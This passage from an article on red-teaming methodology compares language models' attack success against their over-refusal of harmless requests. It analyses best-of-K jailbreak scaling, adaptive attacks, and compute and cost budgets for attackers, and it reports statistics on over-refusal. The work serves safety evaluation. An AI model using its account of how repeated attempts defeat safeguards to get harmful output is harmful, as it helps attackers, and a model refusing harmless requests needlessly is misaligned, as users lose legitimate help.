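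These predictions depend on the two curves being normal and equally wide, which a single pair of rates can't confirm. d′ also depends on the attack. If H comes from requests under attack and F from harmless requests sent plainly, a stronger attack will lower both H and d′ without any change to the model. Values of d′ are therefore comparable only if the models were tested with the same attack or equally strong ones.

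There is good evidence that a model's caution (c) can change without much change in its discrimination (d′). Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, sent the same requests to 13 models while varying the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusing unsafe requests (average c of 0.30) than when it emphasised direct answers (0.55). Setting aside variation due to other factors, the type of prompt explained about 29% of the variation in c but only 8% of the variation in d′. Differences between models explained 91% of the variation in d′. The results are less certain for the three proprietary models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, because cost limited the researchers to 28 to 30 requests for each, compared with 850 for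 each of the other ten.

A business that adds "refuse anything risky" to its chatbot's instructions may well reduce the chatbot's attack success rate, but this doesn't mean the chatbot has become better at recognising risk. Two tests of the same model can also give different results because their system prompts differ, so the system prompt belongs in the conditions, C, of the threat model.

### What a successful attack has to cost

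Having a higher d′ doesn't automatically make Permissive the better choice. Someone who has to take the models as they are needs to weigh Strict's two fewer successful attacks against its 25 extra wrongful refusals. Let A be the cost of a successful attack and R the cost of a wrongful refusal. Over 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the total costs are

Strict: 4A + 30R

Permissive: 6A + 5R

Strict causes less total harm only if 2A is greater than 25R, so one successful attack must be more harmful than 12.5 wrongful refusals. That is easy to believe if the attacks yield help with weapons and the wrongful refusals make people spend a minute rephrasing, but harder if the attacks yield rude jokes and the refusals stop a security team from analysing malware during a break-in.

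Real services don't receive equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. With n harmless requests for every harmful one, the break-even figure becomes 12.5n. The figure falls to about 3 if four in five requests are harmful, as might happen on a service that handles only accounts already suspected of abuse, and rises to about 1,240 if one request in 100 is harmful.

This formula exaggerates the case against Strict if most of the harmless requests are easy. The 30% and 5% come from counterparts that closely resemble harmful goals, but most real traffic doesn't. Suppose a service receives 20 such borderline requests and 1,000 ordinary ones for every harmful request, and that Strict refuses 1% of the ordinary requests and Permissive 0.2%. For each harmful request, Strict then makes 13 extra wrongful refusals, 5 of them borderline and 8 ordinary, and prevents 0.02 extra attacks. Its break-even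 figure is 13/0.02, or 650. Treating all 1,020 harmless requests as borderline would give 12,750. A tester should therefore measure over-refusal on close counterparts, to compare how well the models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and separately on ordinary requests, to estimate the burden on users.

The break-even figure also changes greatly with small changes in the number of successful attacks. If Strict had failed on 5 agreed harms instead of 4, the original 12.5 would have been 25. If it had failed on 6, Strict would have no advantage over Permissive, however heavily successful attacks were weighted against refusals of harmless requests.

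A developer who can move the threshold faces a different choice. For a model with a given d′, the criterion that minimises the total cost is

c = ln(nR/A) / d′

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, Strict's criterion is ideal for its d′ if a successful attack is about four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and Permissive's is ideal if the two are about equally bad. If each wrongful refusal counts as 1 and each successful attack as 20, Strict's errors total 110 over the 200 requests and Permissive's total 125, so a customer should choose Strict. But if Permissive's developer lowered its criterion to match Strict's 30% over-refusal rate, Permissive's total would fall to about 37. Permissive may therefore still be the better model to build on.

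### Does one threshold explain real models?

In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit of 21 models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance on OR-Bench was −0.032, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off and 0 no linear relationship. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.80% of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of the toxic ones, while Airavata refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.70% of the toxic ones. This contradicts the pattern expected if every model had the same d′ and differed only in its threshold, since models that refused more harmless requests would then always comply with fewer harmful ones. The researchers conclude that safety has two dimensions and that a model's over-refusal rate is essentially no help in predicting how it will respond to harmful requests.

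The first half of that conclusion is well supported, since Qwen is better than Airavata on both measures. The second half is doubtful because the near-zero correlation depends on Airavata. Without that model, the correlation in the published results is about −0.40. With only 20 models left, this could still be due to chance (p is about 0.08), but it is too far from zero to support a claim of "no information".

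The way the audit measured harmful compliance may also have weakened the correlation. A model that replied to a toxic prompt with something harmless, such as a correction of its premise, counted as safe even though it hadn't refused. The two judge models also agreed closely on over-refusal (r = 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance (r = 0.356), and random measurement errors tend to pull correlations towards zero. Marshall and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of 32 models on OR-Bench that found a strong correlation between blocking toxic prompts and wrongly rejecting harmless ones. That correlation is easier to find because a general tendency to refuse raises both rates.

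A trade-off is much clearer when researchers make a single model stricter. In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist attacks that spread a harmful goal over several turns of conversation. They repeated the training with different radii for a penalty that limits how much training disturbs the rest of the model. They measured how often each version refused XSTest's safe prompts and the average success rate of seven multi-turn attack methods. The last column of the table applies the formula for d′ to their results.

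| Penalty radius | Safe prompts refused | Multi-turn attack success | Implied d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.15% | 31.32% | 1.65 |
| 0.05 | 17.23% | 27.14% | 1.55 |
| 0.1 | 22.93% | 25.61% | 1.40 |
| 0.2 | 47.52% | 23.63% | 0.78 |

Attack success falls at every step as refusals of safe prompts rise, but each additional point of over-refusal brings a smaller reduction in attack success. Moving from 0.01 to 0.05 raises over-refusal by 5.1 percentage points and lowers attack success by 4.2 points. Moving from 0.1 to 0.2 raises over-refusal by 24.6 points and lowers attack success by only 2 points.

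These results are compatible with the audit's because the audit compares different models, while the sweep compares versions of one model. Making any one model more cautious also makes it refuse more harmless requests. But some models are so much better than others at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that a chart of many models may show little sign of this trade-off.

The sweep doesn't fully support a one-threshold account either. If the training had moved only the threshold and left d′ at 1.65, a version that refused 47.52% of safe prompts should have had an attack success rate of about 6%, but the actual rate was 23.63%. The most likely explanation is that the harsher training also made the model worse at telling safe prompts from harmful ones. However, these values of d′ are rough, because the safe prompts were single messages, while the attacks ran over several turns and succeeded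 if any one response was harmful.

Li and colleagues also provide a comparison at nearly equal over-refusal. Training the same Llama model with another method, W-DOOR, produced a version that refused 11.75% of safe prompts, close to the 12.15% in the table's first row. Its multi-turn attack success rate was 59.28%, almost twice TRACE's 31.32%. Before any of this training, Llama refused 5.48% of safe prompts and attacks succeeded about 60% of the time, so W-DOOR more than doubled wrongful refusals with almost no gain against these attacks.

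### Two scores that change after release

BioTIER shows both the trade-off and its limits in models that the public can use. It sorts its prompts into three risk tiers:

- Catastrophe Avoidance has 249 prompts on a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, which a model should refuse for general users.
- Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern has 149 prompts on riskier research topics that verified scientists should be able to ask about but the general public should not.
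- Related Biology has 144 harmless prompts that a model should answer for anyone.

The refuse score is the percentage of prompts in the first two tiers that a model refuses, and the permit score is the percentage of Related Biology prompts that it answers. The over-refusal rate is 100 minus the permit score. Marshall and colleagues sent every prompt ten times to each of 52 models as a direct question with no jailbreak, so the refuse score doesn't measure resistance to a determined attacker.

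The share of harmful prompts refused ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but the models that refused the most harmful prompts answered the fewest harmless ones. Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, and Claude Opus 4.7, which refused 95.5% of the harmful ones, answered 78.7%. Their wrongful refusals were concentrated in the themes closest to the boundary between harmful and harmless, so a test without those themes would have made both models look much better.

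The middle tier may include contested requests, because a developer could decide to let everyone ask about dual-use research. The Catastrophe Avoidance tier alone is closer to a set of agreed harms.

Both scores can change after a model's release. Marshall and colleagues retested four models on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refuse score had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8's refuse score held steady, and none of the four permit scores moved by more than about two points.

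SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5's permit score rose from 37.3% on 29 October to 56.7% on 5 November, while its refuse score stayed near 99%. Over about a month, Grok 4.7's refuse score fell from 88.5% to about 80%, and its permit score rose slightly.

SecureBio attributes the changes in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to filters around the models. In Gemini's first run, no refusals came from such a filter, but by July almost all of them did. A service with a separate filter can refuse a request in at least two places, each with its own threshold and its own ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Adjusting one of them can greatly change one score while barely affecting the other score.

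Testers should measure attack success and over-refusal at the same time and on the same service. Safeguards can change between tests, so an attack success rate from May and an over-refusal rate from July may describe a combination of safeguards that no user encountered.

### Plots, ceilings and composites

Once a tester has both rates, there are several ways to compare models. The least controversial is a plot of over-refusal against attack success. If one model is at least as good as another on both measures and better on at least one, it is the better model. Testers can settle many comparisons this way without deciding how bad a wrongful refusal is relative to a successful attack. The models that no other model beats by this test form the Pareto frontier. In Al Hasan and Biswas's OR-Bench results, only two models are on the frontier: Qwen 2.5 32B (0.17% over-refusal and 0.00% harmful compliance)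 and Mistral 7B (0.04% and 13.79%).

Comparing the two rates can't settle the choice between two models on the frontier, or between Strict and Permissive. One option is to set a ceiling on over-refusal, exclude every model above it and rank the rest by attack success. A ceiling of 10% would exclude both Strict and the program that refuses everything. Ceilings are easy to explain and suit a buyer who knows how many wrongful refusals customers will tolerate.

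But a small change in the ceiling on refusals of harmless prompts can change which model ranks first. With a ceiling of 25% on BioTIER's harmless prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first at refusing harmful ones. At 22%, Sonnet 4.6 is excluded and Claude Opus 4.7 ranks first. At 20%, Opus 4.7 is excluded too, and Claude Opus 4.8 ranks first with a refuse score of 94.9%. The tester should therefore set the ceiling before seeing any results. Even then, a developer who knows the ceiling has little reason to reduce over-refusal further once its model is just below it.

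A composite combines the two rates into a single score, usually a weighted average. With a weight of w on refusing harmful requests, a BioTIER composite would be

score = w × refuse score + (1 − w) × permit score

Marshall and colleagues publish the two scores side by side, but their figures show how much would depend on w:

| Weight on refusing harm | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
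| 50% | 86.35 | 87.10 |
| 73.4% | 91.06 | 91.04 |
| 80% | 92.38 | 92.14 |

Opus scores higher with equal weights, and Sonnet scores higher once w is above about 73%. The middle row gives the result if the tester simply counts correct responses across all 542 prompts instead of choosing a weight. Because 398 of the prompts are harmful, this gives the refuse score a weight of 73.4%, which puts Sonnet ahead by two hundredths of a point. With 20 more harmless prompts and the same permit scores, Opus would have been ahead.

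Scale AI gives each model a risk score, based on yes-or-no questions about how much harmful help each response contains, and a separate over-refusal score. Lower is better for both. In results last updated in September 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 12.96 for risk and 21.07 for over-refusal, and OpenAI's o3 scored 16.01 and 7.42. With equal weights, o3 has the better combined score, 11.7 to Claude's 17.0. With 90% of the weight on risk, Claude does better, 13.8 to 15.2. The order reverses when risk gets about 82% of the weight.

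The leaderboard ranks models by risk alone and shows their over-refusal scores beside the ranking. Claude 3.5 Haiku and o3-mini tie for seventh place with almost identical risk scores of about 30, although Haiku refused 13.16% of the benign prompts and o3-mini refused 5.65%.

A composite score that puts most of its weight on safety can still rank a program that refuses everything above a useful model. If refusing harmful prompts counted for 80% of the score, a program that refused all of BioTIER's prompts would score 80, while GPT-5.5 could have scored at most 73.8 in its first run, even if it had answered every harmless prompt.

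There is still a good case for composite scores, because anyone choosing one model has to weigh the two errors somehow, and writing down the weights at least lets others criticise them. A hospital can calculate w if it knows its mix of requests and has estimated how bad each error is. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, Strict and Permissive break even when a successful attack is counted as 12.5 times as bad as a refusal of a harmless request. This corresponds to a weight of 12.5/13.5, or about 93%, on preventing attacks.

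A public ranking has no such figures because its readers run different services. A children's tutoring company and a malware laboratory could reasonably choose opposite models from the same results. It is more useful to publish both rates for each model and, for any pair where the plot doesn't show which is better, the break-even number of wrongful refusals per prevented attack. Readers of the invented comparison would then see that, with equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, Strict is worth choosing only if they would accept more than 12 wrongful refusals to prevent one successful attack. They could adjust that figure to their own mix of requests.

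## Giving automated attacks the same budget

Strict's 4% and Permissive's 6% on the agreed harms are failure rates for a single attempt, but an attacker who gets a refusal can try again. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same request may fail several times and then succeed, and software can repeat it thousands of times. A tester can therefore make either model look worse by giving it more attempts than the other.

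### From one attempt to fifty

Suppose that each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the other attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

For now, assume that p is 4% for Strict and 6% for Permissive on every agreed harm.

| Attempts per goal (invented example) | Strict | Permissive | Gap in points |
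|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 6.0% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 18.5% | 26.6% | 8.1 |
| 20 | 55.8% | 71.0% | 15.2 |
| 50 | 87.0% | 95.5% | 8.5 |
| 200 | about 100% | about 100% | less than 0.1 |

A tester who made 50 attempts per goal on Strict and five on Permissive would report failure rates of 87.0% and 26.6%. Strict would look more than three times as vulnerable, although it resists individual attempts better.

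Allowing the same number of attempts (K) against both models restores their correct order, but the size of the gap between them still depends on K. The gap is widest at about 20 attempts and almost disappears by 200, when attackers have met nearly every goal on both models. It is better to report results for several values of K, because how different the models look depends on which value is chosen.

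A tester who has already made unequal numbers of attempts can often repair the comparison without running new attacks. If x of n attempts at a goal succeeded, the best-of-K rate for that goal is

1 − C(n − x, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that this estimate is unbiased but works only when K is no larger than n. With one success in ten attempts, for example, 126 of the 252 possible sets of five miss the success, which gives a best-of-5 rate of 50%. (Putting the observed 10% into the earlier formula would give only 41%.) The tester can therefore reduce Strict's 50 attempts per goal to a best-of-5 rate and compare it with Permissive's, provided that someone recorded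 the result of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that detailed records of this kind are often missing.

### When 392 attempts compete with one

Published research contains a more extreme mismatch than the invented one. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which Huang and colleagues compared their own attack with an established one on Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for their attack and 0.31 for the established one, and concluded that theirs was more effective. But they had collected 392 responses per goal with their own attack, using a scoring model to pick the most promising, and one response per goal with the established one.

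The 0.89 is in effect a best-of-392 rate. If a single attempt at a goal has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success, so an attack can score well on this measure even if almost every attempt fails. Huang and colleagues may still have had the better attack, but these two rates aren't enough to establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the established attack 392 attempts too, which would have been possible because it generated 500 candidate prompts per goal and used only the last.

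They also tested repetition without any attack by sending Chu and colleagues' prompts unaltered to Llama 2 7B Chat and collecting 50 responses to each, using a setting that makes the output more random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts, compared with 31% in the original single-response test. The best of Chu and colleagues' jailbreak methods had reached 88% on this model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two groups used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Many of the prompts were also harmless, so 83% is a poor measure of danger. Still, a jailbreak's high best-of-50 rate is hard to interpret without the best-of-50 rate for the plain requests.

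Trying several different attacks raises a similar problem. Suppose a tester has ten attacks, and each works on a different tenth of the goals. The best single attack has a success rate of 10%, but the rate is 100% if a goal counts as a success when any of the ten attacks works on it. Researchers have called both kinds of figure "Top-1". Both tend to rise as the tester adds attacks, so a fair comparison needs the same set of attacks for every model and the same rule for combining the results.

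### Why an average hides the growth curve

The table for Strict and Permissive assumes that every goal is equally hard, which is unlikely. Strict's one-shot rate of 4% could also mean that attacks succeed every time on four of the 100 agreed harms and never on the other 96. In that case its best-of-50 rate would be 4%, not 87%. Strict's best-of-50 rate could be anywhere from 4% to 87%, and Permissive's, given its one-shot rate of 6%, could be anywhere from 6% to 95.5%. Nobody can tell from the one-shot rates which model would do better after 50 attempts.

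Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they changed how randomly Llama 2 13B Chat chose its words. Its one-shot rate stayed at about 20% under most settings, but its best-of-49 rate climbed as the output became more random. Many goals became less likely to succeed on a single attempt, while others that had almost never succeeded now had a small chance. A small chance adds little to the average one-shot rate, but the chance of at least one success grows quickly over 49 attempts.

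To predict the growth curve, a tester needs to know how p varies between goals. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that p follows a Beta distribution. Two parameters, α and β, determine the distribution's shape between 0 and 1, and its average is α/(α + β). For a given average, small parameters mean that a few goals are easy and many are nearly impossible, while large parameters mean that all goals are about equally hard.

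Their method, called SABER, starts with n attempts at each goal. If xᵢ attempts at goal i succeed, the log-likelihood of the results, leaving out a constant, is

ℓ(α, β) = Σ [ log B(xᵢ + α, n − xᵢ + β) − log B(α, β) ]

The sum runs over all goals, and B is the beta function, B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b), where Γ extends the factorial to non-integers. A computer finds the α and β that maximize ℓ. This approach accounts for the uncertainty in estimating each goal's p from only a few attempts.

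The next step is to average (1 − p)^K over the fitted distribution, which gives the share of goals that survive K attempts:

1 − best-of-K rate = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + K) / Γ(α + β + K)]

When K is large, this simplifies to the scaling law

best-of-K rate ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × K^(−α)

The share of surviving goals therefore shrinks as a power of K, and a larger α makes it shrink faster. Feng and colleagues say at one point that a small α means rapid growth in risk, but their formula implies the opposite. An earlier paper, *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), derived the same power law from a Beta distribution.

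Consider two further invented models that both have a one-shot rate of 5%. One has p distributed as Beta(0.5, 9.5), so its goals vary widely in difficulty, and the other has Beta(5, 95), so its goals are much more alike. The exact formula gives these rates:

| Attempts per goal (invented example) | Beta(0.5, 9.5) | Beta(5, 95) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 30.7% | 38.8% |
| 100 | 70.9% | 97.1% |
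| 1,000 | 90.4% | over 99.9% |

These two models would look equally safe in a one-shot test, but after 100 attempts, about 29% of the attack goals remain unachieved on one and 3% on the other.

The safety ranking of two real models can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues ran three automated attacks on GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public red-teaming benchmark. For one attack, scored by HarmBench's own classifier, the fitted parameters imply single-attempt success rates of 14.7% against GPT-4.1 mini and 5.4% against Llama. After 1,000 attempts per goal, the measured rates were 92.6% and 97.6%. The fitted curves cross at about 50 attempts, so a tester who stopped at ten would rank Llama as safer, the opposite of the ranking at 1,000. With a different judge, Llama's large single-attempt advantage shrank to less than a percentage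 point at 1,000 attempts but didn't reverse.

### Forecasting attempts that nobody made

Running 1,000 attempts on every goal is expensive, so Feng and colleagues designed SABER to forecast the result from fewer. Their preferred version anchors the forecast to the best-of-n rate that the tester has already measured:

best-of-K rate ≈ 1 − (1 − best-of-n rate) × (n / K)^α

For the invented model with Beta(0.5, 9.5), 29.1% of goals survive 100 attempts. The forecast for 1,000 attempts multiplies this by (100/1,000)^0.5, or 0.316, which leaves 9.2% surviving, for a best-of-1,000 rate of 90.8%. The exact rate is 90.4%. Anchoring the forecast to a measured rate removes β from the calculation and helps when the Beta distribution fits imperfectly.

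To check the method, Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each goal for every combination of three attacks, two models and two judges. They forecast the best-of-1,000 rates from samples of 100 attempts per goal. The forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline that uses each goal's observed success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^K. The baseline does badly because it predicts a zero success rate for any goal with no successes in the sample. A goal with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has about a 61% chance of failing all 100 attempts, but is almost certain to succeed at least once in 1,000.

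SABER's largest error was about six percentage points, on a rate of 88.6%, and it underestimated risk more often than it overestimated it. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. One reason it can fail is that it assumes every goal can eventually succeed, whereas some may never succeed, perhaps because a filter always blocks them. If a share π of goals can never succeed, the best-of-K rate levels off at 1 − π however many attempts the attacker makes. Feng and colleagues give a version of the scaling law with this ceiling.

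The same model can answer the reverse question of how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate, τ. Feng and colleagues call this Budget@τ and estimate it as

Budget@τ ≈ n × [(1 − best-of-n rate) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α)

The number of attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate is a measure of safety that many readers will find easier to interpret than a percentage. An attacker would need about 80 attempts per goal to reach a 95% success rate on the invented model with Beta(5, 95), and about 3,700 on the one with Beta(0.5, 9.5). In three tests on real models, Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per goal to predict that reaching 95% would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The true figures were 484, 320 and 223.

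Estimates of Budget@τ become very sensitive to errors in α when α is small, because 1/α appears as an exponent. Starting from 100 attempts on the Beta(0.5, 9.5) model, the anchored formula gives about 3,400 attempts for τ = 95%. Estimating α as 0.4 instead of 0.5 would raise that to about 8,200.

Any forecast beyond the measured number of attempts also depends on the assumed distribution. Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n attempts per goal generally don't determine the best-of-K rate for K above n, even with an unlimited number of goals. Testing more goals makes the best-of-n rate more precise, but only more attempts per goal provide direct evidence about goals on which attacks rarely succeed. They also give limits that don't assume a Beta distribution. If a share q of goals survives n attempts, the share that survives K attempts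 lies between q^(K/n) and q. For Strict, with n = 1, K = 50 and q = 0.96, between 13% and 96% of goals survive, so the best-of-50 rate lies between 4% and 87%, the two rates given above.

Singh and Singh calculated tighter limits from public data in which Llama 3 models attempted each mathematics or programming problem 10,000 times. The same arithmetic applies to attacks. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama 3 70B left about 3.1% unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The pattern of successes in 16 attempts per problem was compatible with an unsolved share anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6% after 1,000 attempts, while 64 attempts per problem narrowed that range to between 3.1% and 3.2%.

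Beta forecasts from 64 attempts overstated the unsolved share by about 40% on those mathematics problems but understated it on an easier set, predicting 0.001% when the true share was about 0.2%. One problem in the easier set was far harder than the rest, and a Beta curve fitted to the others largely failed to account for it. The equivalent mistake in red-teaming would be to forecast that attackers will meet nearly every goal when they would still fail at a few.

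SABER's small errors show that forecasts can be useful for the attacks and models Feng and colleagues tried, but forecasts for other attacks and models may be less accurate. Singh and Singh recommend reporting measured rates separately from forecasts, along with the limits that apply without a forecasting model.

### When one attempt affects the next

These formulas all assume that attempts are independent and that p stays the same for a given goal. These assumptions are reasonable when software sends separate requests and ignores the replies. They fail when an attacker rewrites a request after reading the refusal, and Kazdan and colleagues exclude such adaptive attacks from their method. They also fail if the service suspends an account after several suspicious requests, because every later attempt from that account has p = 0.

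*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) covers three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1) and 7,826 harmful goals. One of its adaptive attacks searched for a working prompt in up to three steps, using the model's replies as a guide. Of its 477 successes against Fable 5, 247 came at the first step. If the remaining goals had succeeded at the same rate in each later step, the total would have been about 720.

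The shortfall has at least two possible explanations. The easiest goals may have succeeded first and left only hard ones, or the later rewrites may have been less effective than the first. A Beta distribution could represent only the difference in goal difficulty. Either way, 1 − (1 − p)^K can't reliably predict an adaptive attack's success rate after K steps from its first-step rate p, so the tester has to run the attack for the full number of steps on every model.

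### Compute as a common scale

Results from equal numbers of attempts are hard to interpret when the attacks work in very different ways. One attempt might mean filling in a template or running a model more than a hundred times to find a promising prompt. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a benchmark that reproduces published attacks, keeps each original paper's settings and plots the success rate against the average number of tokens (pieces of text) per query.

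*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures effort by counting floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A model with N parameters needs roughly 2NL operations to process L tokens. The total includes operations for the model under attack, any model that helps the attacker, and the judge. Some attacks also calculate gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the model's output. The paper counts these calculations at about twice the normal number of operations per token, or more.

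They then plot a risk-compute curve for each model and attack. The horizontal axis is the average compute used per goal, and the vertical axis is the share of goals on which the attack has succeeded so far. Compute to 50% risk is the average compute per goal at which that share first reaches half. If the share stays below half within the study's ten-step limit, they record the value as infinite.

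The curves show differences that don't appear in an ordinary success rate. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B with no safety training, all three types of attack tested reached 100% success within ten steps, but the gradient-based attack needed 6.4 times as much compute as the template-based one to reach 50%.

The most useful result for comparing models comes from Ehghaghi and colleagues, who tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with extra safety training, on 200 harmful goals from HarmBench. Compute is given in trillions of operations per goal.

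| Attack type | Success rate, Qwen3-4B | Success rate, SafeRL version | Compute to 50% risk, Qwen3-4B | Compute to 50% risk, SafeRL version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 0.36 | 0.67 | never reached | 189.0 |
| Iterative rewriting | 0.98 | 0.75 | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Template-based | 0.86 | 0.83 | 21.2 | 24.5 |

The original model resists the gradient-based attack much better than its safety-trained version does, but it resists iterative rewriting much worse. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the reversal to the extra training, which used harmful prompts in natural language, while gradient-based attacks find strings of characters unlike anything in that training. The ranking under iterative rewriting also depends on the amount of compute, with the original model resisting better at low budgets and the safety-trained version resisting better at higher ones.

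A developer could support either ranking by reporting only one row of this table, so the choice of attacks should be justified by the threat model. A gradient-based attack needs direct access to a model's parameters. Anyone can download these two models, so the 0.67 is a real weakness. If a company offered the same models only through a website, an attacker couldn't calculate their gradients, and the other two rows would matter more. An attacker can prepare prompts on a downloadable model and try them on a closed one, but when Ehghaghi and colleagues simulated this with a different pair of models, the success rate levelled off at 0.15. If an attacker can use any one of the three types, the relevant figure is the highest rate in each column, which is lower for the safety-trained version (0.83 compared with 0.98).

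Rankings don't always depend on the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared successive training stages of Tulu 3, an openly documented model, and the same stage was the most robust after safety training under all three attacks. In Franco's study, Fable 5 had the lowest success rate of the three Anthropic models under both attacks that all three faced, but the gaps between models differed greatly from one attack to the other. The adaptive search succeeded on 8.5% of goals for Opus 4.8 and 8.8% for Fable 5.1, while one-shot persuasion succeeded on 3.0% and 7.6%.

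Comparing models by the compute needed to attack them can make larger models look safer than they are. A larger model needs more operations to produce a response, so attacking it takes more compute even if its safeguards are no better. Between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen2.5 in the study, the compute needed to reach 50% risk under the template-based attack rose by a factor of 2.8, while the success rate after ten steps fell only from 0.99 to 0.94. Most of that increase probably comes from the compute needed to run the larger model.

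The other weakness is that outsiders usually can't calculate the compute for a closed model, because the developer doesn't publish its size. *Fair ASR* (2026) makes this objection and adds that counting total operations lumps together resources with different practical limits. An attacker may have plenty of their own computing power but be able to send only a few hundred requests before the service blocks them. *Fair ASR* instead gives every attack the same number of calls to the target model.

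### The cost of a success

Money is the budget that many attackers care about most. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, from a company that tests AI models' cyber capabilities, defines the expected cost per success as

total cost of all attempts / number of successes

If all attempts cost the same, the expected cost of a success is the price of one attempt divided by the success rate. At $1 an attempt, a 1% success rate means an expected cost of $100, which many criminals could afford. Irregular reports that a recent model solved one hacking challenge in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, or $224 per success, and another in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. The challenge with the higher success rate was more than four times as expensive to solve. These tests measured the model's hacking ability rather than its refusals, but the calculation is the same for attacks on safeguards.

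Li and colleagues estimate the effort per successful jailbreak by dividing the average effort spent per goal by the attack success rate. They then divide the result for a defended model by the result for the same model without the defence. A ratio of 3 would mean that the defence tripled the effort needed for a successful attack, whatever unit of effort the tester used.

Differences in the price of an attempt can reverse a ranking. Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents on Strict and 30 cents on Permissive because Permissive is a larger model, and that p is again 4% for Strict and 6% for Permissive on every goal. A success then costs an average of $2.50 on Strict and $5 on Permissive. A budget of $5 per goal buys 50 attempts on Strict and 16 on Permissive, which gives success rates of 87.0% and 62.8%. Permissive is now the harder target, although neither model's safeguards have changed.

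Like a one-shot rate, an average cost can hide how much goals differ. At $1 an attempt, the invented models with Beta(0.5, 9.5) and Beta(5, 95) both cost $20 per success if the attacker makes one attempt at each of many goals. That figure applies to an attacker who will accept any success. An attacker who wants a particular goal and keeps trying until it succeeds would spend about $25 on average on the Beta(5, 95) model. On the Beta(0.5, 9.5) model, the average is infinite because some goals have such a tiny p that they take an enormous number of attempts. A tester can avoid this problem by reporting the median cost and the share of goals not achieved after a fixed amount of spending.

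Irregular also notes that cost is the wrong measure when a failed attempt would alert the defenders or expose the attacker. The chance of success in the first few attempts then matters more than the price of thousands. Prices also fall over time, so a tester should record the number of tokens as well as the dollars. When no attempt succeeds, the formula divides by zero, and the tester should report how much the search cost, because failing after spending $10,000 is much better evidence of safety than failing after spending $2.

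### Choosing what to equalize

| Equal budget | What it holds constant | What can still differ between models |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How many chances the attacker gets at each goal | The length, compute and price of an attempt |
| Compute | The arithmetic operations that the attack uses | The number of attempts, which is smaller for a larger model |
| Money | What the attacker spends | The number of attempts, which depends on current prices |

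None of these budgets guarantees an equally capable attacker. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, because a stronger one had become available. The number of goals and the attack settings were the same, but some of Fable 5.1's higher failure rate may reflect better attacks. Franco therefore trusts the direction of the difference more than its size. Franco also abandoned an iterative attack on Fable 5.1 when the credits ran out, so the comparison excludes that attack.

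Giving both models the same number of attempts is the best way to compare how well their safeguards work, as long as the tester also uses the same attacks, attacker model and length limits. An equal compute budget is more useful for comparing different attacks on one model, where each response from the target takes the same compute. A dollar budget comes closest to measuring the risk that a deployed service creates, and *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the dollars an attacker would need to find a reusable jailbreak. Human attackers are usually limited by time.

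A tester who can make 10,000 attempts on each of Strict and Permissive can attempt each of the 100 agreed harms 100 times and directly estimate every best-of-K rate up to K = 100. The tester can then publish the whole curve for each type of attack, along with the average price and compute per attempt, so that readers can work out how often an attacker with the budget they assume would succeed.

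## Dividing human attackers' time fairly between models

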